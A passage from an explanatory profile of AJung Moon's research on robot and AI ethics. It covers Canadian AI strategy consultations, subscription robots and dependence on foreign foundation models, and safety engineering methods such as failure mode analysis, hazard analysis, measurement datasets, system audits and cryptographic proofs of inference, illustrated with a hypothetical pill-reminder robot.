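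The boldest proposal is to test new ways of sharing money and control with workers. Companies that could show their workers were engaged and satisfied with their jobs would get grants or tax breaks. Some firms would try profit-sharing or cooperative ownership, so that the sanders would gain if the robot doubled output. Joint committees of workers and managers, or regional robotics councils, would give workers a formal say in decisions.

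These ideas mostly help people who keep their jobs. If the cabinet maker dismissed ten sanders and surveyed the remaining thirty employees, it might report high job satisfaction and collect its grant. The authors criticise existing retraining programmes, including $50 million over four years in the 2024 federal budget, but their own proposals focus on adopting robots well and offer little to workers who have already been replaced. A steward in Ontario also wouldn't have much influence over a foreign company that owns the robot's software.

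### Who was consulted

The brief draws on roundtables that the Open Roboethics Institute (ORI) held at the Canadian Robotics Council's 2024 and 2025 symposiums. According to the brief, participants from industry, unions and universities agreed that automation tends to disappoint when companies fail to involve workers. ORI's *Reflecting on Worker Impact at the CRC Robotics Symposium* reports that participants also raised worker displacement and the uneven distribution of risk.

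This is thin evidence for a national policy. The brief does not give the number of participants or how many of them worked alongside robots. According to the Canadian Robotics Council's programme entry, *From Dialogue to Design* (2025), the 2025 roundtable was a 90-minute session on a Thursday afternoon, which a warehouse worker on shift would have found hard to attend. The session's main purpose was to improve a draft toolkit. One of the discussion questions was why workers need to be involved, which assumes that they do. Rismani hosted the session, and Moon is not among the five people named in the entry.

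Some evidence from elsewhere also supports consulting workers. Several companies at the 2024 symposium described robotics projects they had left incomplete because they had not consulted workers, and companies don't usually volunteer their own mistakes. In *Humanoid robots roll into work, raising new questions for HR*, the economist Milena Nikolova told Canadian HR Reporter that European firms with good worker representation adopt more robots. Consultation may make robots easier to introduce, or well-run firms may be better at both consulting workers and introducing robots.

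The government's own consultation was much more contentious. In an open letter of 6 November 2025, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject "National Sprint" on AI Strategy*, 41 organisations and 123 individuals refused to take part. They objected to the thirty-day timetable, leading survey questions, and the lack of human rights and civil liberties representatives on the task force. They wanted the deadline moved to 2 February 2026 and announced a rival People's Consultation on AI.

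Rismani had co-written a brief for the process, but she also signed the letter rejecting it. She had probably already sent the brief, since the letter came six days after the official deadline. The list of signatories does not include Moon or ORI.

ORI then also took part in the rival process. Open Roboethics Institute's *Community Roundtable* (2026) invited the public, including people without a technical background, to an evening session in Montréal on 25 February to discuss their concerns and prepare submissions to the People's Consultation. Moon no longer ran ORI by then, so the event is weak evidence of her opinion of the dispute.

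Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, wrote in *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026) that the official consultation had drawn more than 11,000 submissions and that the strategy reflected people's concerns. The complaint that the questions were leading could still be valid despite the large number of replies.

### Rented robots and foreign software

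AI for All warns that Canada relies too heavily on foreign suppliers of computing power. In September 2026 Moon and Leah Davis, a doctoral candidate at McGill, raised a similar concern about robots in the home. *The Danger of "Rosie the Rental"* (Davis and Moon, 2026) asks readers to picture the robot maid from the cartoon *The Jetsons* on a monthly contract whose terms can change at any time.

They concede that subscriptions have benefits. A family that could never pay the full price of a robot might manage a monthly fee, and the company can update the machine regularly. But a customer may own the robot's body without owning the software that makes it work. Customers could spend thousands of dollars and still have no right to repair the robot, resell it or keep using it after the company ends support. An elderly man who relies on a robot to cook and clean can't easily refuse if the company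 triples the fee.

The robot's manufacturer may be in a similar position. Many manufacturers are starting to use foundation models, large general-purpose AI models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so that their robots can understand speech, recognise objects and plan actions. If the AI company raises its prices or withdraws access, the manufacturer may have to pass on the cost or stop selling the robot. Hospitals could face the same problem on a larger scale.

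Davis and Moon also argue that a manufacturer can't properly vouch for the safety of a model it didn't build. Suppose the robot mistakes a hot pan for a cold one and hands it to the man. The manufacturer may be sued even if the fault lies in a model whose training it couldn't examine. There are few reliable methods for testing the whole robot, from the model to the moving arm.

The argument about dependence is strongest for models that run on the AI company's own computers. Some developers let anyone download their models, and a manufacturer that keeps its own copy does not have to worry that the supplier will switch it off. The manufacturer would still struggle to find out how the developer trained the model, so the safety problem would remain. Owning the model outright would not remove every risk either, since a robot that stops receiving updates may become unsafe in other ways.

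The Canadian robotics firms that Davis and Moon had spoken to over the previous year mostly avoided the problem by using well-tested, locally developed machine learning techniques instead of foundation models. Davis and Moon do not say how many firms they spoke to. They want the government to support this cautious culture before competition weakens it, though that would not protect families who buy robots from abroad.

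The editorial asks policymakers to consider incentives, ownership, accountability and safety, but it doesn't propose a particular law. Parliament could, for example, require companies to support a home robot for ten years or give owners a right to repair it. Neither would help the man whose fee tripled unless the law also limited price rises. In the case of the hot pan, Parliament would have to decide how the manufacturer and the AI company should share liability, and what the AI company must disclose.

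*Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper on AI that acts in the physical world through robots and other machines, makes more specific recommendations: mandatory testing and certification, and clearer rules on liability. Certification would fit Davis and Moon's concern about safety, but the tester would need to repeat it whenever the supplier changed the model, because earlier results might no longer apply. The paper reviews policies in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, so it does not identify the gaps in Canadian policy.

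Moon and Pierre Larouche of the Université de Montréal lead a project called "Filling the governance gaps in embodied AI for Canada", according to IVADO, a Montréal-based AI research consortium. The project belongs to a programme that aims to overcome the usual opposition between innovation and regulation. McGill University reported in November 2026 that Moon was leading an IVADO-funded project on how AI regulation affects Canadian robotics, which is probably the same one. Neither IVADO nor McGill gives any findings.

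## How does she think ethics principles can be put into practice?

Moon and her co-authors think developers should look for ethical problems the way aircraft engineers look for dangerous faults, by studying the whole system, including the people around it, before anyone gets hurt. She came to this view after using simpler methods for some years as a consultant. Almost all of the work is co-authored, and Shalaleh Rismani, who did her doctorate in Moon's lab, is first author of much of it.

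### From principles to a roadmap

An engineer who hears that a robot must be "fair" still doesn't know what to build. Suppose a company makes a home robot that reminds elderly people to take their pills. Fairness might mean that the robot understands a Punjabi accent as well as a Newfoundland one, or that it works equally well for customers with poor internet connections. Each goal needs its own test, and the engineer can't work out from the word "fair" which test to run or what score is good enough.

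AI ethics principles are plentiful. In *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) analysed 100 of them from 29 countries, along with 121 attempts to implement them. These attempts included 28 pieces of software and 26 guidelines, which are often nearly as abstract as the principles. Tidjon and Khomh concluded that developers lacked effective tools and practical training. The IEEE committee's three steps for norms also left designers a lot to work out.

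Moon first tried to put ethics principles into practice through work for clients. In 2017 she, Rismani and Jason Millar wrote a 51-page ethics assessment of predictive algorithms for the BC Safety Authority, which enforced safety rules for equipment such as lifts and boilers in British Columbia. A regulator's predictions can affect where it sends inspectors. If inspectors had rarely visited small towns, their records would show few faults there, and an algorithm trained on those records might lead the regulator to keep sending them elsewhere. In an outside assessment of this kind, the client's staff explain the system, the assessors report the problems they find, and the client decides what to change.

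The Foresight into AI Ethics toolkit, which ORI released in 2019, helps a team write its own "ethics roadmap", a plan for handling the ethical issues in its project. ORI published a version of the toolkit for health care in March 2020. A team working on the pill robot might list the people affected, such as the owner, the daughter who set it up and the pharmacist. It could then work out where their interests conflict and make someone responsible for each problem. Writing its own plan costs a team less than hiring consultants, but the team has to judge its own work.

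By 2023, companies could choose from many AI ethics frameworks. Qiang, Rhim and Moon (2023) compared several in a case study, *No Such Thing as One-size-fits-all in AI Ethics Frameworks*, and argued that no single one suits every organisation. This is plausible, since a start-up with five engineers can't run the same process as a hospital with an ethics board. But a company that chooses its own framework can choose the least strict. A case study of how well frameworks fit an organisation also can't show which one prevents the most harm.

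### How a working robot can fail socially

Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis since 1949 to list the ways a device might fail and decide which to fix first. In 2021 Rismani and Moon proposed a social version for AI. In *How Do AI Systems "break" Socially and Ethically*, Rismani described it as combining the ordinary method with Millar's idea of "social failure modes", and illustrated it with a simple proof of concept about people interacting with AI.

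The pill robot shows why a social version might help. Even if its clock, speaker and medicine list all worked perfectly, it could still announce "Time for your antidepressant" in front of the owner's visiting neighbours.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, set out seven steps for the ordinary method. A team first lists what the product must do, in this case remind the owner to take her medicine. It then identifies a possible failure, such as naming the drug in front of visitors. Third, it describes the effect, that the neighbours learn something private, and scores its severity from 1 to 10. Fourth, it looks for the cause, here that the robot can't detect whether its owner is alone, and scores how often the failure is likely to occur.

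In the fifth step, the team decides how it could detect the failure, perhaps by testing the robot in a room full of guests, and scores that too. The team then multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number. Finally, it recommends changes, starting with the failures that have the highest numbers.

The table compares this failure with a more dangerous one, using invented scores.

| Failure | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
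|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names an antidepressant in front of visitors | 6 | 5 | 4 | 120 |
| Repeats a reminder, so the owner takes heart medicine twice | 10 | 2 | 5 | 100 |

A high detection score here means the failure is hard to catch, which is the usual convention according to EBSCO's reference entry on the method. The 2022 paper describes the scale the other way round, with 10 for the failures most likely to be detected. This is probably a slip, because it would make easily caught problems look more urgent.

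If the robot plays a chime instead of naming the drug, the embarrassing failure's frequency score might fall from 5 to 2, and the product of its three scores from 120 to 48. But the original ranking was wrong by most people's standards, because it put embarrassment at a tea party ahead of a possible overdose. Al dalain, Beithou and colleagues (2024) note that the usual calculation gives the three scores equal weight. The scores are also only rankings. A severity of 10 is worse than a 5, but multiplication treats it as twice as bad, which nobody has established.

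Small changes in the guesses can also change the ranking. If the team had scored the double dose's frequency as 3 instead of 2, its product would have been 150 and it would have come first. A sensible team would investigate any failure that could kill someone, whatever its product.

### Hazards that no single part causes

Failure analysis works through a product's functions one at a time, so it can miss harms that arise when every part works correctly. Suppose the pharmacist cuts the owner's prescription from two pills a day to one. The owner's daughter refills the pill box correctly but doesn't know she also has to update the robot, which keeps giving two reminders a day. The owner trusts the robot and takes the next day's pill at the second reminder.

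Hazard analysis can deal with cases like this. It is a safety-engineering procedure for finding how a system could cause harm before anyone uses it. Moon's group uses a form called System Theoretic Process Analysis, which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts it into a guideline for AI teams without safety training.

The analyst starts with the losses people want to avoid, which can include privacy or independence as well as life, and decides which parts of the system to study. The analyst then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part and what information comes back. For the pill robot, the diagram would include the pharmacist, the daughter, the robot and the owner, and would show that no information passes from the pharmacist to the robot.

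The analyst next looks for control actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances, such as giving a reminder for a dose that the pharmacist has cancelled. The analyst then works out how each could happen and writes a requirement to prevent it. For example, the company might require the robot to stop its reminders and call the daughter if nobody has confirmed the prescription for a month. That creates a new risk of missed doses, which is one reason to repeat the analysis.

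Rismani and her co-authors tried the method on a Dutch system meant to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian system for adjusting insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They had to broaden the usual idea of a loss to include, for the storyboards, the loss of creativity and diversity. They also found unsafe actions that came from poor communication, as when a team builds a model from data that another group collected and has no way to report problems to that group.

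The case studies show that people can apply the method to quite different kinds of AI, but not that it finds more hazards than other methods, because nobody analysed the same systems another way for comparison. Rismani did the analyses herself, and her co-authors and subject experts checked them. Only four people piloted an early draft of the guideline, and their comments mainly helped make its language clearer. An earlier paper, *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Delos Santos and Moon, 2023), applied both failure analysis and hazard analysis to image generators and found that each could uncover social and ethical risks, but that is also a demonstration by the method's supporters.

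### What practitioners said

The paper that set out the seven steps, published at a conference in 2023, drew on Rismani's interviews with 30 people who handled ethical risks at six technology companies. She spent about five minutes introducing each method, with a car tyre as the example for failure analysis and a new surgical technique for hazard analysis, and then about ten minutes discussing it with the interviewee.

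Participants strongly agreed that the methods would bring useful structure to their work. Their existing practices were a mix of brainstorming, literature searches, software tests and reviews that some product teams could skip. Many already knew a method similar to failure analysis. Hazard analysis was less familiar, and they thought it would take more training and more cooperation between teams.

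Participants' main doubts were about their employers. Companies reward product teams for launching products, and ethics work can delay a launch. One product manager thought the methods were so far from the engineering culture that companies would need to hire a new type of person. Another participant said that people can't tell whether some ethical risks have a 10 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of occurring, which is a problem for a method that relies on scoring that chance. Participants also wondered how to analyse a general-purpose model that has no fixed use.

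The participants gave first impressions. They had no expertise in safety engineering and had not tried either method on a real product, and most worked for large multinationals. Their opinion of a method may not match how useful it is in practice. Rismani and colleagues also accept that neither method can settle whether a technology is good for society. A hazard analysis might make software that guesses people's gender slightly safer, but it would not address the objection that nobody should automate such guesses.

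CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, has also recommended failure analysis for AI. Its *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* presents the method as a way to catch ethical problems before they cause costly delays. That argument might appeal to product teams working to a deadline.

### What existing tests measure

Once a team has identified a possible hazard, it needs a way to check whether the hazard is present. Moon's group therefore collected measures that researchers had already proposed. The resulting Responsible AI Measures Dataset, published in 2025, contains 791 measures from 257 papers. An entry might be a formula for comparing loan approvals between groups or a questionnaire about whether users trust a system.

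To build the collection of measures in *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) searched two large computing libraries for papers published from January 2017 to August 2023, followed citations and asked experts for more. At least two researchers screened each paper. The team then sorted the measures by ethics principle, by the part of the system tested, and by the hazard and harm each might reveal.

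About 90 per cent of the measures concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, with fairness alone making up 46 per cent. Very few concerned dignity, solidarity or responsibility. About 57 per cent tested the model and 43 per cent its output, with some overlap. Only about 3 per cent tested the whole system, mostly for energy use and emissions.

Testing the model alone can miss many problems. The pill robot's speech software might recognize every accent equally well in a quiet laboratory. But it might fail in a kitchen with the extractor fan on for the customers whose speech is hardest for it to recognize, and they then couldn't ask the robot to repeat a reminder.

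Only 27 per cent of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. One well-known rule of thumb is that a disadvantaged group should be selected at a rate at least 80 per cent of that of the most advantaged group. If a bank approves half of men's loan applications, for example, it should approve at least 40 per cent of women's. Applying even this rule takes judgement. None of the papers discussed using its measures for long-term monitoring.

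Most seriously, Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. A company could therefore improve its scores without knowing whether its users were better off.

The collection covers what researchers published, which may differ from what companies use. Counting the measures also can't show which ones are accurate, and sorting them involved judgement. The researchers left out AI in robots and other physical machines, which is a particularly awkward omission for a roboticist's group. A developer of the pill robot could take a measure of speech recognition from the dataset, but would have to look elsewhere for one designed for a robot in its owner's kitchen.

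### Audits of whole systems

In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) looked for audits that examine how the parts of a system work together. They begin with the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had changed the control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked training in how to respond when it went wrong. Aviation already had mandatory audits for such problems, and they think AI needs something similar.

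They gathered 4,259 documents and kept 58. This ratio doesn't show what share of AI audits look at the whole system, because 1,443 of the documents were duplicates and the search also caught papers about using AI to audit other things. But finding only 58 suggests that the field is small.

The 58 documents covered three kinds of connection. In the pill robot, an auditor could check whether the speech software passes the right words to the reminder software, whether the robot suits a home with visitors, and whether it still works after another company updates the AI model inside it. Audits of the third kind, connections between separate AI systems, were the least developed. Researchers usually studied either the supplier's model or the finished product, and rarely traced a problem from one to the other.

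Nearly two-thirds of the documents only proposed an audit. Fewer than 5 per cent referred to an established standard or certification, and about three-quarters of the audits were internal. Some of the audits tested less than was claimed. One audit of systems for diagnosing skin cancer, for example, measured only the models' performance. Just 7 per cent of the documents dealt with robots.

Davis and colleagues did not judge whether the audits achieved their aims, so the review can't show which ones work. They searched mostly academic databases, in November 2024, and may have missed audits by companies and community groups. They also excluded IEEE and ISO standards, so a standard may already fill some of the gaps.

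The review explains why good audits are difficult. Insiders can see the data and the model, but they are judging their own work. Outsiders are more independent but may not get access. Robot makers that depend on another company's foundation model may not get access either.

### Can a developer prove its claims?

Some researchers hope to get around the access problem with cryptographic proofs, which can let a company show that it ran a particular computation without handing over its model. Customers could then check a claim without having to trust the company.

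There is a good case for this. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) point out that customers of a cloud service can't tell whether the model they paid for produced the answer. The maker of the pill robot might test an excellent model and then receive answers from a cheaper one. Owning a copy doesn't fully solve the problem, because outsiders can't recompute a trained model to confirm that it is what its producer says it is, according to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026).

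Full proofs have taken hundreds of seconds per question for models with billions of parameters, which is too slow for everyday uses such as telling an owner whether she has taken her pill. Anchuri and colleagues check samples of the computation instead, which cuts the time needed to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds. In their experiments on an image classifier and a language model, Llama-2-7B, every way of cheating they tried failed, though someone else may find one that works.

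Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that such proofs can make people trust a developer too much. To prove a claim mathematically, researchers first have to turn a messy governance question into something a computer can check. Paris, Moon and Guo argue that existing technical approaches rest on shared assumptions that nobody has examined properly, and that mistakes at this stage leave loopholes for dishonest developers.

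For example, the pill robot's maker might prove that every answer came from a model that passed a safety test. The proof could be valid even if the test never included a changed prescription or a noisy kitchen. Customers might see the word "verified" and assume the whole robot was safe.

This is a good reason to be careful about what a proof covers, but proofs are still useful. A proof that the right model answered would still reveal whether a supplier had secretly switched to a cheaper one. Supporters of verification have also recognised some of its limits. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), an early case for claims that outsiders can check, treats such claims as only one part of trustworthy development, alongside developers' values, the involvement of affected communities and the law. Paris and colleagues want to combine technical checks with non-technical ones. The disagreement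 is mainly about how much to trust a technical proof when the other checks are weak.

### Do any of these tools reduce harm?

This research doesn't show that these methods reduce harm. The case studies found possible hazards, the interviews recorded opinions, and the two reviews described tests and audits that others had proposed or carried out. No study compared the harm caused by products developed with these methods with the harm caused by similar products developed without them.

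The best argument for safety engineering methods is their record in other industries. According to the 2022 interview paper, they have greatly reduced accidents in aviation and medical devices. But their adoption in medical devices and cars came with new regulation and changes inside companies, so the methods can't be credited with all of the improvement. A software company that only copies the diagrams may benefit much less.

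Finding a hazard also helps only if someone acts on it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), by researchers outside Moon's group, argues that people knew beforehand about the dangers behind disasters such as Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, but social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. The practitioners who worried about launch dates described a milder version of the same problem.

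A maker of pill robots could test hazard analysis fairly by having some teams use it and others follow their usual process, then counting missed and repeated doses in customers' homes over a year. Privacy would be harder to measure, because an owner may never find out what the neighbours heard.
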